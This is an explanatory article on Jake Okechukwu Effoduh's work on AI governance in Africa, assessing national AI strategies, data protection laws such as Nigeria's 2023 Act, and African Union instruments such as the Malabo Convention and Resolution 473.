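# Jake Okechukwu Effoduh on the regulation of AI in African countries

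## Effoduh's survey of African AI policy, and how the picture has changed

Jake Okechukwu Effoduh is a Nigerian-born legal scholar who studies how African states adopt and regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Effoduh is an assistant professor at Toronto Metropolitan University's Lincoln Alexander School of Law, in Canada. Effoduh published a first survey of the subject in 2020, when hardly any African government had a plan for AI. About seventeen have one now. No African state appears to have passed a general AI law, so the continent's binding rules on AI come mostly from laws written mainly for other purposes, such as protecting personal data.

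### Career and writings

According to *Jake Okechukwu Effoduh*, a page on Osgoode Hall Law School's website from the doctoral years, Effoduh earned a first law degree at the University of Abuja in 2010 and master's degrees at Oxford in 2015 and at Osgoode, part of York University in Toronto, in 2017. The page also lists eleven years as a radio journalist with BBC Media Action in Nigeria. Effoduh's doctoral thesis, "Masquerade Dance in Tennis Shoes", examines how AI gains legitimacy in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa and what that means for human rights there. Effoduh interviewed senior politicians, judges, software developers, activists and officials in the three countries. According to a profile by Osgoode, Effoduh found that the governments were keen to use AI in public services, differed in how much they cared about its effect on human rights, and were importing systems that could leave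 the continent dependent on foreign infrastructure.

The same profile credits Effoduh with "leading the drafting process for Nigeria's comprehensive AI policy". It gives no title or date for that policy, and other biographies make weaker claims. Toronto Metropolitan University's profile, *Jake Okechukwu Effoduh*, says Effoduh "informed" AI rules and policy in several countries, including Nigeria. The World Economic Forum says Effoduh has contributed to AI policy in seven countries. It seems safe to say that Effoduh took part in the Nigerian drafting, but the size of the role is unclear.

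Open AIR, a research network on African innovation, published Effoduh's survey, "7 Ways that African States are Legitimizing Artificial Intelligence", in October 2020. In November 2021 Effoduh wrote a twelve-page brief, "Towards a Rights-Respecting Artificial Intelligence Policy for Nigeria", for two digital rights organisations, Paradigm Initiative and Global Partners Digital. In August 2024 Effoduh, Akpudo and Kong put forward five ideas for African rules on the data that AI systems use, in *Toward a trustworthy and inclusive data governance policy*. All three belonged to the Africa-Canada AI and Data Innovation Consortium, a research group that applies AI to epidemics and climate disasters, and Effoduh had been its chief counsel.

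Effoduh's later work is much more openly critical. In 2020 Effoduh had noted without complaint that Kenya's new data protection law met European Union standards. Effoduh and Mudeyi (2025), in *TWAILing AI Governance*, argued for a "decolonial approach" to AI policy as a way out of technological dependency. (TWAIL stands for Third World Approaches to International Law, a school of scholarship on the colonial inheritance in international rules.) Effoduh (2026), in *Decolonizing the governance of artificial intelligence in Africa*, examined the African Union's AI strategy and national initiatives in Morocco and Nigeria, and concluded that they import foreign models with little adaptation to African settings, which Effoduh calls "normative mimicry".

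### Strategies, policies and laws

A national AI strategy is a government plan that sets aims for AI over several years. Yilma and Wodajo (2025), in *Strategy as Governance*, call such plans "aspirational documents". A strategy does not ordinarily create institutions, and its aims do not bind companies or anyone else until a legislature or ministry turns them into law. "Policy" is a looser word, and in some countries it is the name for a strategy. Ethiopia and Rwanda, for example, both have AI "policies" that serve as strategies.

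Courts and regulators can enforce laws, but not plans. Many general laws apply to AI even though their drafters had other purposes in mind. A data protection law, for example, applies when a lender's AI system scores a named applicant, but not when a similar system forecasts a harvest from soil and weather records. An AI-specific law is a binding statute written to govern AI itself. Ethiopia's draft AI law would ban certain AI systems and impose criminal penalties for violations, but it has no binding force until the legislature passes it.

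Some binding legal instruments deal with AI but are not general AI laws. Since 2021, Mauritius has had rules on investment advice that firms give using robots or AI. Shehu and Onunwa (2025), in *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025*, describe these as the country's only specific law on AI and note that they cover only investment services. A 2022 Ethiopian regulation set up the Ethiopian AI Institute and gave it, among other tasks, the power to regulate private AI research. Counts of "AI laws" in Africa differ partly because some include cases like these and others do not.

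### The seven categories of 2020

Effoduh wrote the survey in response to reports that called AI adoption in Africa "slow" or "low". Effoduh thought this was changing, and named the new period "AI normative emergence in Africa". The survey does not formally define the phrase, but Effoduh appears to use it to mean that states had begun to accept AI as a legitimate tool of government and to make rules for it. The wording resembles a well-known 1998 account by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, in which a norm emerges, cascades as states copy one another, and is finally taken for granted. Effoduh also writes of a coming cascade, but of "the technology" rather than the rules for it.

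Effoduh sorts the evidence under seven headings, each with a list of countries.

| What states were doing | Examples from the survey |
|---|---|
| Developing national AI strategies | Mauritius's 70-page strategy; Botswana's action plan for science, technology and innovation |
| Setting up agencies, task forces and commissions | Kenya's Blockchain and AI Taskforce; a presidential commission in South Africa |
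| Making laws and regulations | Kenya's data protection law; Senegal's start-up act |
| Reforming the public sector with AI | Anti-epidemic robots in Rwanda; gunshot detection in South Africa |
| Supporting education, training and research | An AI faculty at Egypt's Kafr El Sheikh University; South Africa's Centre for AI Research |
| Building partnerships | Google's AI lab in Ghana; Zimbabwe's facial recognition programme with the Chinese company CloudWalk |
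| Working toward a pan-African approach | A 2019 declaration by African ministers; the African Union's working group on AI |

Effoduh reports some of the hopes behind this activity. Egypt projected that AI would contribute 7.7 percent to its GDP by 2030, and Botswana expected AI infrastructure to help make it a high-income country by 2036. But Effoduh warns that AI "is not a silver bullet" and that states should "be critical of techno-heroic expectations", because AI may intrude on privacy and autonomy, displace jobs, deepen inequality and bias, and be used to dominate Africans.

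The warning is sound, but Effoduh does not apply it to the cases in the survey. The survey lists facial recognition programmes in Zimbabwe and Uganda among its partnerships without comment, alongside drones that carry blood and AI that protects elephants. By 2024, however, Effoduh and colleagues were citing facial recognition in Uganda as an example of how a state can expose its citizens' data to abuse.

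### Where the survey goes wrong

The survey is uneven as a record of regulation. Three of its seven headings (public sector reform, education and partnerships) cover the use of AI, training and business deals, and contain almost no rules. Some entries have little to do with AI, such as blockchain in Kenyan ministries or an agreement between Ethiopia and the Chinese company Alibaba on an electronic trade platform. One concerns Estonian soldiers who used unmanned vehicles on patrol in Mali, which is hardly an act of an African state. Effoduh's title does refer to ways of "legitimizing" AI, and a government that buys drones or opens an AI faculty helps make the technology acceptable. Still, the length of the list is a poor measure of how much African states regulate AI.

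The survey is more plainly mistaken about start-up laws. Effoduh writes that Senegal became the second country in Africa, after Tunisia, "to pass AI start-up legislation". Yet the survey describes the Senegalese act as a general start-up framework that grew out of a policy hackathon. Both acts define what a start-up is and give qualifying firms an official label that carries tax relief and other benefits. Firms can apply whether they sell AI or accounting software. Neither act regulates how AI systems are built or used. Yilma and Wodajo looked for AI legislation across the continent in 2025 and found only bills, in Morocco and Ethiopia.

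Effoduh also expected that Zambia and Mauritius "may soon be proposing AI-targeted bills". Mauritius made its narrow rules on investment advice the next year, while Zambia produced a strategy instead of a bill in 2024.

Effoduh lists Mauritius, Egypt, Zambia, Tunisia and Botswana under the heading on strategies. Mauritius had published a national AI strategy in 2018, and Egypt had published one or was about to. Zambia had a master plan for electronic government and Botswana had a plan for science and innovation, both of which included AI. Tunisia had an action plan toward a strategy it had not yet written. The list is defensible because the heading says "developing", but only one or two of the five had a national AI strategy in the sense used in later counts.

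In 2024, four years after the survey, Effoduh and colleagues cited it as the source for a list of states that had introduced "AI data policies or strategies", including Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Rwanda, Senegal, Mauritius and Tunisia. The survey lists only Egypt, Mauritius and Tunisia under strategies. It includes Benin for a digital neighbourhood in Cotonou, Ghana for Google's lab and for its support of a treaty on autonomous weapons, Rwanda for robots and drones, and Senegal for its start-up act and a planned "AI city". *AI governance in Africa*, a case study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, dates Rwanda's strategy to 2022 and those of Benin, Ghana and Senegal to 2023, all after the survey. The list is therefore roughly right for 2024, but the survey is the wrong source for it.

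### How many states have a strategy

The OECD's case study also has the fullest recent count, listing seventeen African states with a national AI strategy, based on information up to April 2026. It calls Mauritius, Egypt, Rwanda and Tunisia "early movers". The other thirteen, which followed from 2023 on, are Ghana, Benin, Senegal, Zimbabwe, Algeria, Ethiopia, Mauritania, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya, Lesotho, Libya and Nigeria. The African Union has 55 member states, so more than two thirds still have no strategy. The total is slightly uncertain because the OECD lists Lesotho both as an adopter and as a state still developing its strategy, and gives Zimbabwe two entries, for 2023 and 2026.

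Other surveys reach different totals because they cover different regions and years and treat drafts differently. They include *Sub-Saharan Africa*, a review by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, and allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026), an analysis by the legal scholars Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u.

| Source | Date | Countries covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | April 2026 | All of Africa | 17 states with a strategy |
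| Yilma and Mutung'u, in allAfrica | June 2026 | All of Africa | Over a dozen since Mauritius in 2018 |
| Yilma and Wodajo | 2025 | All of Africa | Close to a dozen |
| Shehu and Onunwa | October 2025 | 20 countries in detail | More than half had published or drafted one |
| CNTI | January 2022 to June 2025 | Sub-Saharan Africa | 14 states adopted a strategy or policy |

Even the dates of individual strategies are uncertain. Yilma and Wodajo date Algeria's strategy to 2021, while the OECD dates it to 2024, and the two sources differ by a year for Ghana and Rwanda. Governments write, approve, publish and launch a strategy at different times, and a source can treat any of these steps as its adoption.

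The total has probably not changed much since April 2026. The OECD had already counted both Libya, which has since adopted an ethics charter and launched its 2026–2030 strategy (Whitehead, 2026, *Libya Adopts AI Ethics Charter and Launches National AI Strategy 2026–2030*), and Zimbabwe, whose Cabinet approved a charter of ethical principles in November to guide its own 2026–2030 strategy (Whitehead, 2026, *Zimbabwe’s Cabinet Approves National AI Charter*). Gabon might be added next. Its officials and their development partners reviewed a draft strategy at the end of November, and the government was moving to finalise it (Whitehead, 2026, *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*).

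South Africa, which has one of the continent's largest economies, has gone backwards on AI policy. Its government published a draft policy for comment on 10 April 2026 and withdrew it on 26 April (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules*). In November, the officials working on a new version told Parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to brief its members. By then, members of parliament were considering a dedicated AI act, according to Whitehead (2026) in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*.

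### AI-specific laws

No African country appears to have a general AI statute in force. CNTI found no AI legislation adopted by any Sub-Saharan state between January 2022 and June 2025, though Namibia was reportedly drafting a bill. In the allAfrica analysis, which covered the whole continent in June 2026, Yilma and Mutung'u listed Kenya and Ethiopia as having tabled draft AI laws, and Morocco, Egypt and Nigeria as considering legislation. In July, Digital Policy Alert still recorded Nigeria's AI legislation only as proposals.

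Kenya's bill would create an AI Commissioner and an advisory committee to regulate AI systems. Whitehead (2026) reported on 4 December, in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, that a Senate committee had advised the Senate not to proceed with it. The committee wants a national policy before legislation. Kenya has had a national AI strategy since March 2025, so the committee apparently considers a strategy and a policy to be separate steps. Its advice does not in itself end the bill, but one of the two drafts furthest along in Africa is now in doubt. Yilma and Wodajo point out that Morocco, by contrast, proposed bills without first having a strategy.

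### Money and execution

A strategy can exist for years without a budget or an office to carry it out, and some recent surveys try to measure this. Shehu and Onunwa scored twenty countries as of October 2025 on twelve criteria, with a maximum of 24 points. The criteria cover policy design, the capacity to implement the policy (budget, participation, projects under way), governance and accountability (laws, ethics, monitoring), and engagement abroad, including foreign investment. Egypt and Ethiopia scored highest, with 20 points each, and Kenya and Mauritius each scored 19.

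Few of the twenty governments had a dedicated multi-year AI budget. Kenya had committed 152 billion shillings, about $1.1 billion, to its strategy up to 2030, mainly for infrastructure. Ethiopia gave its AI Institute 1.13 billion birr, roughly $7.7 million, in the 2025 budget, up 42 percent in a year. Mauritius set aside 25 million rupees for AI in the public sector. Egypt's strategy has milestones for one, three and five years but no budget lines. Most other governments relied on donors or on general technology budgets that officials can easily divert. Shehu and Onunwa found that monitoring, transparency and legal enforcement were the weakest areas.

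Their scores, like Effoduh's list, should be read with some caution, because a high score is a sign of activity and only partly of regulation. Egypt scores 20 out of 24 without a binding AI law. In Ethiopia's favour, they mention a planned $250 million data centre for bitcoin mining and AI, which a Russian company is to lead.

The Global Index on Responsible AI, published by the Global Center on AI Governance, is closer to a measure of law. It checks whether each country has a legal framework covering a set of governance topics. According to Le360's *Africa’s AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026), Africa averaged 21.79 points out of 100 in the 2026 edition, the lowest of any region, against a world average of 35. Fully binding frameworks covered 4.68 percent of the African indicators, and 79.5 percent had no specific regulation. Le360 does not list the African countries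 behind these averages. The index attributes the gap to differences in administrative, technical and financial capacity, not to a lack of political ambition.

Officials describe similar problems. The OECD, drawing partly on a March 2026 workshop in Nairobi with government representatives and experts from twelve African countries, found that funding and skills often run out after the pilot phase, development aid is falling, and responsibility for AI is scattered across ministries that have barely begun to coordinate. Yilma and Mutung'u add in the allAfrica article that some governments have yet to set up or fund the bodies meant to carry out their strategies. They doubt that AI statutes would fare better while earlier technology laws go largely unenforced. The drafting may be part of the cause. Plantinga, Shilongo and colleagues, in *Responsible artificial intelligence in Africa*, found that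 many African AI strategies and ethics frameworks were emerging without regard to whether governments could implement them.

Effoduh's reading of 2020 has partly held up. It was right about the direction of policy at a time when the usual view was that little was happening. The number of AI strategies grew from one or two to about seventeen in under six years, and AI agencies spread too. Rwanda approved one in June 2026, which Whitehead (2026), in *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency*, called the first in Africa, although Ethiopia's institute is older. Effoduh was also right that general laws would apply to AI before any AI-specific law did. Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, found relevant rules on data, finance, cybersecurity and consumer protection in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. They thought the main difficulty was often that so many laws and regulators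 share responsibility.

The claim that some states had "begun taking active steps toward domestic regulatory oversight" has held up less well, if oversight means law made for AI. Like most writers on the subject at the time, Effoduh also took announcements largely at face value, and had no way to tell which plans governments would carry out. Effoduh listed Botswana, for example, among the states with strategies because its Cabinet had approved an action plan in September 2019 and was to send it to Parliament. Six years later, Shehu and Onunwa still placed Botswana among the countries at the drafting stage.

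## Data protection law as a substitute for AI law

A data protection law sets rules for how organisations may collect, use and share information about identifiable people. In the 2020 survey, Effoduh argued that three such laws already apply to AI: Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019, South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act, and Nigeria's Data Protection Regulation of 2019. None of these laws is about AI, but Effoduh thought that their applicability "can be inferred" where an AI system uses personal data.

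The inference is sound, but Effoduh could have strengthened it by citing particular provisions. Data protection laws often have a rule on automated decisions, meaning decisions about a person that a computer system makes with little or no human judgment. Kenya's Act gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based only on automated processing if it significantly affects them. South Africa's Act has a similar rule for decisions based on profiling. Salami and Nwankwo (2024), in *Regulating the privacy aspects of artificial intelligence systems in Nigeria*, cite the Act as one of the African laws that also provide for an explanation of the decision. Nigeria's 2019 regulation gave no right to refuse an automated decision, but it required organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" before collecting their data.

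### The 2020 guidelines for Nigerian public institutions

In a footnote to the 2021 policy brief *Towards A Rights-Respecting Artificial Intelligence Policy for Nigeria*, Effoduh looked more closely at the *Guidelines for the Management of Personal Data by Public Institutions in Nigeria* (2020). The guidelines came from the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA), which wrote Nigeria's data protection rules at the time. They apply the 2019 regulation to ministries, agencies, state and local governments, and companies in which the government owns shares. Effoduh picked out four rules that bear on AI.

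| Rule | What it provides | How Effoduh reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1a | Public institutions must protect personal data whenever they process it, by automated means or not | An institution that processes personal data with AI may be liable for any harm that results |
| 2.3f | An institution needs consent before it makes a significant decision about a person "based solely on automated processing" | An institution needs consent before it makes a significant decision based on an automated system |
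| 2.9d | An institution's privacy policy must describe the technical methods it uses to collect and store personal information | The same |
| 3.1b | Nobody may be tracked, traced or subject to "automatic or digital decisions" without an Act of the National Assembly or the person's consent | The same, for automated decisions |

Effoduh's version is broader than the text in two places. It leaves out the word "solely" from rule 2.3f, which lets an agency avoid the rule by having an official approve each decision. It also attaches liability to "any harm", while the guidelines attach it to a breach of their own terms or a misuse of shared data. The sanction is severe on paper, since a breach is an offence for which senior officers are personally liable even after they leave office. But an institution can harm someone with a bad AI system without breaching the guidelines.

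Rule 2.9d does little to regulate AI. NITDA's examples of technical methods are cookies and web tokens, which an institution could describe without mentioning that it uses AI. Rule 3.1b is the strongest of the four because it covers automatic decisions without requiring them to be "solely" automatic.

### A welfare agency with and without personal data

Suppose a Nigerian agency uses bank records and household details to give every welfare recipient a fraud score, and its software stops payments to anyone who scores above a certain level. The agency is processing personal data, so rule 2.1a requires it to protect that data. No official takes part in the decision and the loss of income is significant, so rule 2.3f requires the recipient's consent. Rule 3.1b requires either consent or an Act of the National Assembly. If such an Act exists, the two rules conflict, because rule 2.3 requires consent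 "even where another legal basis for processing also applies". The guidelines do not settle which rule prevails.

The agency can also avoid two of the rules. It can have an official approve each stopped payment, which takes the decision outside rule 2.3f even if the official never disagrees with the software. Or it can present the score as crime prevention, which is one of the exceptions to the consent rule. Rule 3.1b would probably still apply in both cases, but the guidelines set no conditions for the Act that would satisfy it. None of the four rules obliges the agency to explain the score, so the recipient would have to rely on the 2019 regulation for an explanation.

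Now suppose the agency is deciding where to launch the programme, and its software ranks whole districts by poverty using rainfall records and satellite images of farmland. A mistake could leave thousands of poor families without support. The four rules and the 2019 regulation would still not apply, because they cover only systems that use information about identifiable people, however much damage a system can do.

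### The state as data processor and rule-maker

Effoduh called the regulation and the guidelines "progressive and commendable" but "largely insufficient", partly because Nigeria had no comprehensive data protection statute and partly because the government was the country's largest data processor, as NITDA had acknowledged in the guidelines. NITDA, a government agency, wrote the rules, received institutions' impact assessments and decided whether they had broken the rules, while also leading the state's work on digital services and AI. Effoduh concluded that Nigeria needed an independent data ombudsman.

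The brief does not describe the ombudsman's powers or how the office would relate to the commission that legislators were then proposing. Under the *Data Protection Bill 2020*, that commission was to be an "impartial, independent and effective regulatory authority" over the public and private sectors. Effoduh welcomed it as a step in the right direction, and may have seen it as filling much of the ombudsman's role.

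In 2024 Effoduh and colleagues extended the proposal to the whole continent, arguing that the government is usually the largest data processor in any country. They also cited United Nations figures from 2022, which showed that 33 of 54 African states had a data protection law, 6 were drafting one and 10 had none, with no information on the other 5. The total has since risen quickly. Chinasa Okolo, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, counted 38 of the African Union's 55 members in *Operationalizing Comprehensive Data Governance in Africa* (2024). Raji reported about 44 by December 2025 in *Enforcement of Data Protection Laws in Africa* (2026).

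*Data Governance Across Africa*, a tracker run by CIPIT, a law and technology centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, also listed 44 states with a data protection law and seven with no general law in April 2026. Only 37 states had a working data protection authority, so at least seven had a law without a fully working body to enforce it. Weak regulators are now a larger problem than missing laws, which have become much rarer since Effoduh wrote.

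### Nigeria's 2023 Act

The 2024 article says that Nigeria "is proposing" a data protection commission, but it cites the 2023 Act that created the commission. The sentence is probably left over from the 2021 brief, which has an almost identical one. The mistake matters because Nigeria is the article's main example, and the Act is the best available test of what Effoduh had asked for.

The *Nigeria Data Protection Act, 2023* gave the country a comprehensive statute and set up the Nigeria Data Protection Commission to enforce it. Section 7 declares the Commission independent, but other sections give the government a good deal of influence over it:

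- The President appoints its head, the National Commissioner, on the recommendation of the minister.
- Four of the seven seats on its governing council go to officials from the justice ministry, the communications ministry, the central bank and a law enforcement agency. One goes to the private sector and none to civil society.
- The President can remove a council member, again on the minister's recommendation, if satisfied that this is in the interest of the Commission or the public.
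- The minister can issue general policy directives, which the Commission must follow.

The regulator is now a separate body with its own statute, which is an improvement on NITDA, but it still falls well short of an independent ombudsman who could confront the government.

Section 37 of the Act gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person consents, or a written law authorises it and sets suitable safeguards. The organisation must also let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

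The welfare recipient would be better off under the Act than under the guidelines alone. The agency could no longer rely on a law that contained no safeguards, and the recipient could complain to the Commission or sue for damages. But the Act keeps the word "solely", so an official's routine signature could still defeat the claim. Salami and Nwankwo found another weakness in the Act, which requires organisations to tell people that they use automated decisions and what the consequences may be, but omits the 2019 regulation's duty to explain the logic. The regulation was still in force alongside the Act when they wrote, and they advised the Commission to read the two together. DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Nigeria* still lists the 2020 guidelines among the rules for public institutions.

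The Act exempts police and security agencies from several duties when they are dealing with crime or national security, including the duties to assess a high-risk system before using it and to tell people about automated decisions. The right in section 37 is in a different part of the Act and appears to still apply. It is of little use to people who do not know that a computer made the decision, though the Act does let them ask.

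The Commission has begun to use its powers. In July 2025 it fined the pay-television company MultiChoice 766 million naira, about $500,000, for unlawful data transfers and intrusive processing (TechCabal, *Why African countries are using data protection laws as backdoor*). It also settled with Meta (WeeTracker, *Africa Data Watchdogs Hand Down Fines, Prison Terms As Enforcement Ramps Up*). Early in 2026 it gave universities and colleges 21 days to prove they complied with the law (Tech Hive Advisory, *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa January February 2026*). As reported, none of these actions was about an automated decision.

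The record is thinner where the state is at fault, which was Effoduh's main concern. In 2024, sensitive records from Nigeria's national identity agency were on sale online for 100 naira each, about six US cents. Okolo could not establish what the Commission had done about it by July of that year. South Africa's regulator fined its country's justice department 5 million rand in 2023 for security failures before a ransomware attack and for failing to notify people afterwards. An African data regulator can therefore act against its own government, but the Nigerian Commission does not seem to have done so on a comparable scale.

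AI developers in Nigeria also show little sign of treating the law as binding on them. Salami and Nwankwo looked at the websites and privacy policies of six AI systems used in the country, including a banking chatbot and a tool for detecting illness in infants. None of the developers disclosed there how they had collected their training data or on what legal basis. This does not prove a violation, but without that information, people whose data the developers may have used have nothing to challenge.

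### A foundation for AI law

Okolo makes a similar case to Effoduh's but is clearer about its limits. Writing for Brookings (2024), Okolo called data governance "a viable pathway toward regulating AI", since most African countries already had data protection laws and hardly any had rules on AI. The precedent was the European Union, where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) laid the groundwork for the AI Act. In the longer paper, Okolo described data governance as a "complement" to AI regulation as well as a pathway to it. Governments would first have to extend their data laws to cover data quality, responsible sharing and the working conditions of people who label data for AI companies. They would also have to enforce these laws, and Okolo noted that organisations often ignore enforcement notices and that there is little information on whether offenders pay their fines.

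The European precedent supports building on data protection law but not relying on it alone, since the EU had one of the world's strictest data protection laws and still decided it needed an AI law. Effoduh's position is close to Okolo's in practice, because the 2021 brief recommends a national AI policy in addition to better data protection.

Some African governments are rewriting their data laws with AI in mind. *Africa's Data Protection Reforms*, a study published by the Future of Privacy Forum in March 2026, compared the content of recent and proposed reforms in Nigeria, Kenya, Angola, Ghana, Mauritius, Botswana and Seychelles, and the reasons for them. It did not measure enforcement. AI was the driving concern in only one of the seven countries, so TechCabal overstated the case when it presented the study as evidence that African states are using data protection law as a "backdoor" to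 regulate AI.

Most African rules on automated decisions closely follow Article 22 of the GDPR, but Angola's draft law goes much further. It covers "semi-automated" decisions, which would make it harder for an agency to avoid the rules by adding an official's signature. People could demand human involvement and an explanation of an AI system's decisions. Lenders would have to explain the algorithms they use to score borrowers, and organisations would have to take steps to prevent discrimination. Unauthorised scraping of personal data would be a crime.

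Ghana's 2025 bill would also require automated decisions to be explainable, open to challenge and subject to human oversight. The other five countries had different priorities. Nigerian legislators wanted social media companies to open local offices and app developers to register with the Commission. Kenya was responding largely to enforcement problems and to an inquiry into Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that had collected Kenyans' biometric data. Mauritius wanted to attract outsourcing business from Europe, while Botswana and Seychelles were replacing laws that had worked badly or never taken effect.

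The Future of Privacy Forum also gives an example from Senegal, where the data protection authority refused to let an employer use facial recognition to record attendance and told it to find a less intrusive method. This is probably the best support for Effoduh's original argument, because the regulator stopped an AI system without an AI-specific law. It could do so under the older data protection law because faces are personal data.

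### Group harms, safety and liability

Critics of this approach can point to harms that data protection law was not designed to address, such as harm to groups. TechCabal describes a 2025 audit of ten credit-scoring algorithms in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa, which found consistent bias against businesses led by women. At one large Nigerian lender, the loan approval rate was 23 percent lower for women, although they had a 17 percent better repayment record than men. A woman the lender rejects can contest that decision under section 37, but she cannot tell from her own file that the system disadvantages women in general.

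The *Nigeria Data Protection Act, 2023* does let the Commission open an investigation without a complaint and order a company to stop processing data. It also requires organisations to process data fairly and keep them accurate. Salami and Nwankwo argue that training a system on biased data could violate the accuracy rule, but they think the Commission would need further guidance, and help from other regulators, to deal with bias. The objection is therefore strongest for systems like the district ranking, which harm a group without using personal data.

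Data protection law leaves a larger gap in safety. Nigerian farmers use AI tools that recommend crops and detect plant disease, mostly from data on soil and fields. If the advice is wrong and the harvest fails, data protection law does little to help them. A medical system does use personal data, so its developer must keep patients' records secure and have a lawful reason to use them. But the Act does not require anyone to test whether the system makes correct diagnoses before a hospital relies on it. A regulator might try to treat a wrong diagnosis as inaccurate personal data, but this would be a roundabout way to regulate medical safety.

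Liability under the Act is similarly narrow. Section 51 lets people recover damages for harm caused when a data controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use the data), or a data processor working on its behalf, violates the Act. The injured person must therefore show a breach of data protection rules, not only that the AI system was defective. A company that sells a faulty model to a hospital but never handles patient data may be neither a controller nor a processor. An injured patient would then have to sue the company under consumer protection or negligence law.

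## African Union standards and rules borrowed from Europe

National data protection laws leave large gaps, and Effoduh looks partly to the African Union for standards to fill them. In the 2024 article, Effoduh and colleagues advise governments to align their data policies with the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, the Malabo Convention and Resolution 473. They also praise the African Union's 2022 Data Policy Framework. These texts and the AI strategy that the African Union adopted in 2024 differ considerably in legal force.

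| Instrument | Date | Legal force | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Charter | 1981 | Treaty, binding on states that have ratified it | Human rights in general |
| Malabo Convention | 2014, in force since 2023 | Treaty, binding on states that have ratified it | Electronic commerce, personal data, cyber security |
| Resolution 473 | 2021 | Not binding | AI, robotics and human rights |
| Data Policy Framework | 2022 | Not binding | A common African data market |
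| Continental AI Strategy | 2024 | Not binding | AI for development, and its risks |

The Data Policy Framework is meant to help states harmonise their data laws and build the infrastructure to store and process data within their borders. It gives individuals no enforceable rights.

### What the two treaties say about automated decisions

The rights in the African Charter apply whatever tools a government uses, although the Charter does not mention computers. If errors in police face-matching software led officers to arrest mostly members of one ethnic group, the arrests could breach the Charter's guarantees of liberty and non-discrimination. A privacy complaint would be harder to bring because the Charter has no article on privacy, though Effoduh and colleagues count privacy among the values it establishes. A complainant would have to rely on dignity or another right, or persuade the African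 Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights to read privacy into the text.

The Commission hears complaints under the Charter but cannot compel a state to follow its findings. Many complaints also end before the Commission rules on their merits. According to its *Final Communiqué* (2026), in July 2026 the Commission decided five complaints on the merits, found eight of nine others inadmissible and struck out twelve that the complainants had not pursued diligently.

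The African Union (2014) dealt with personal data more directly in the Malabo Convention. According to WILMap, a legal database at Stanford University, the treaty needed fifteen ratifications and took nine years to get them. UNOAU, the United Nations office to the African Union, reported that in June 2024 the African Union's Peace and Security Council was still urging the remaining members to ratify the treaty and write it into national law.

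Effoduh and colleagues write that neither treaty has provisions that "directly apply to AI". This is true only in that neither text mentions AI. Article 14(5) of the Malabo Convention protects people from decisions that have legal or other substantial effects on them and are "based solely on automated processing of data intended to evaluate certain personal aspects". A bank makes such a decision when it lets an AI system reject loan applicants because the system predicts they are unreliable. The rule is stricter than section 37 of Nigeria's 2023 Act in having no exceptions for contracts, consent or national laws, but the word "solely" leaves the same loophole as in Nigeria.

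The rule in Article 14(5) seems to cover all personal data, because it refers to data in general and the next paragraph, on transfers abroad, plainly covers personal data of every kind. A government could still argue that the rule covers only data on matters such as health, ethnicity or religion, because the article is headed "Specific principles for the processing of sensitive data".

Other articles of the Convention also affect AI. In a state that has ratified it, processing biometric data, which would include facial recognition, requires the data protection authority's authorisation. The authority must be independent, may not take instructions from anyone, and can fine organisations or stop their processing. Nigeria's Commission would not meet this standard because it has to follow ministerial directives. Effoduh and colleagues suggest that national statutes and an ombudsman could add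 some "enforcement teeth", but the Convention already obliges its parties to create much of what the ombudsman would provide.

These duties fall on states, and individuals may not be able to rely on them directly in court. In Nigeria and many other common-law countries, courts apply a treaty only after parliament has enacted it. The article is therefore right to treat the treaties as a foundation for national law, although it understates what the Malabo Convention already contains.

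### Resolution 473 and imported technology

Resolution 473 deals with AI by name. The African Commission adopted it on 25 February 2021 as a *Resolution on the need to undertake a Study* (2021). It asks the states that are parties to the Charter to:

- keep the development and use of AI compatible with the Charter;
- fit technology imported from other continents to African needs, and give serious weight to African values when they make rules for AI;
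- make AI decisions easy to understand for the people they affect;
- work toward a comprehensive legal and ethical framework for AI;
- keep AI systems with far-reaching consequences under meaningful human control.

The resolution also calls on the African Union to develop a regional regulatory framework. It is worded as a set of requests ("calls on", "urges" and "appeals"), so a state that ignores it breaks no legal duty unless it also violates the Charter or another binding law. Effoduh and colleagues write that the Commission "resolved" that states should adapt imported technology, which is a little too strong. They also leave out the requests for a legal framework and for human control, although these come closest to regulation.

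The request about imports is close to Effoduh's concern with dependence on foreign systems, but the resolution does not explain how to carry it out. Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic system trained on data from European patients. The hospital could translate the screens, test the system on local patients, or insist that the developer retrain it on African data. Any of these might count as fitting the system to African needs, and the resolution does not say who would check. Effoduh and colleagues want developers to train systems for African use on African data and, if possible, to develop them with Africans.

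The study that the Commission promised in the resolution may give more detail. The Commission produced it four years later as the *Study on human and peoples' rights and artificial intelligence* (2025). Amnesty International's *DRAFT Study on human and peoples' rights and artificial intelligence* carried the Commission's call for comments on the draft. The study was not among the documents that the Commission adopted in July 2026, though the Commission did review draft guidelines on technology companies' responsibilities.

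### The Continental AI Strategy

The African Commission had asked for a regional regulatory framework, but the African Union adopted a development plan with a chapter on regulation. Its Executive Council, made up of ministers from the member states, endorsed this plan, the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), in Accra in July 2024. The strategy's summary lists five focus areas: using AI's benefits, addressing its risks, building capabilities such as electricity supply and skills, cooperating within Africa and abroad, and attracting investment. A later chapter adds governance as a sixth.

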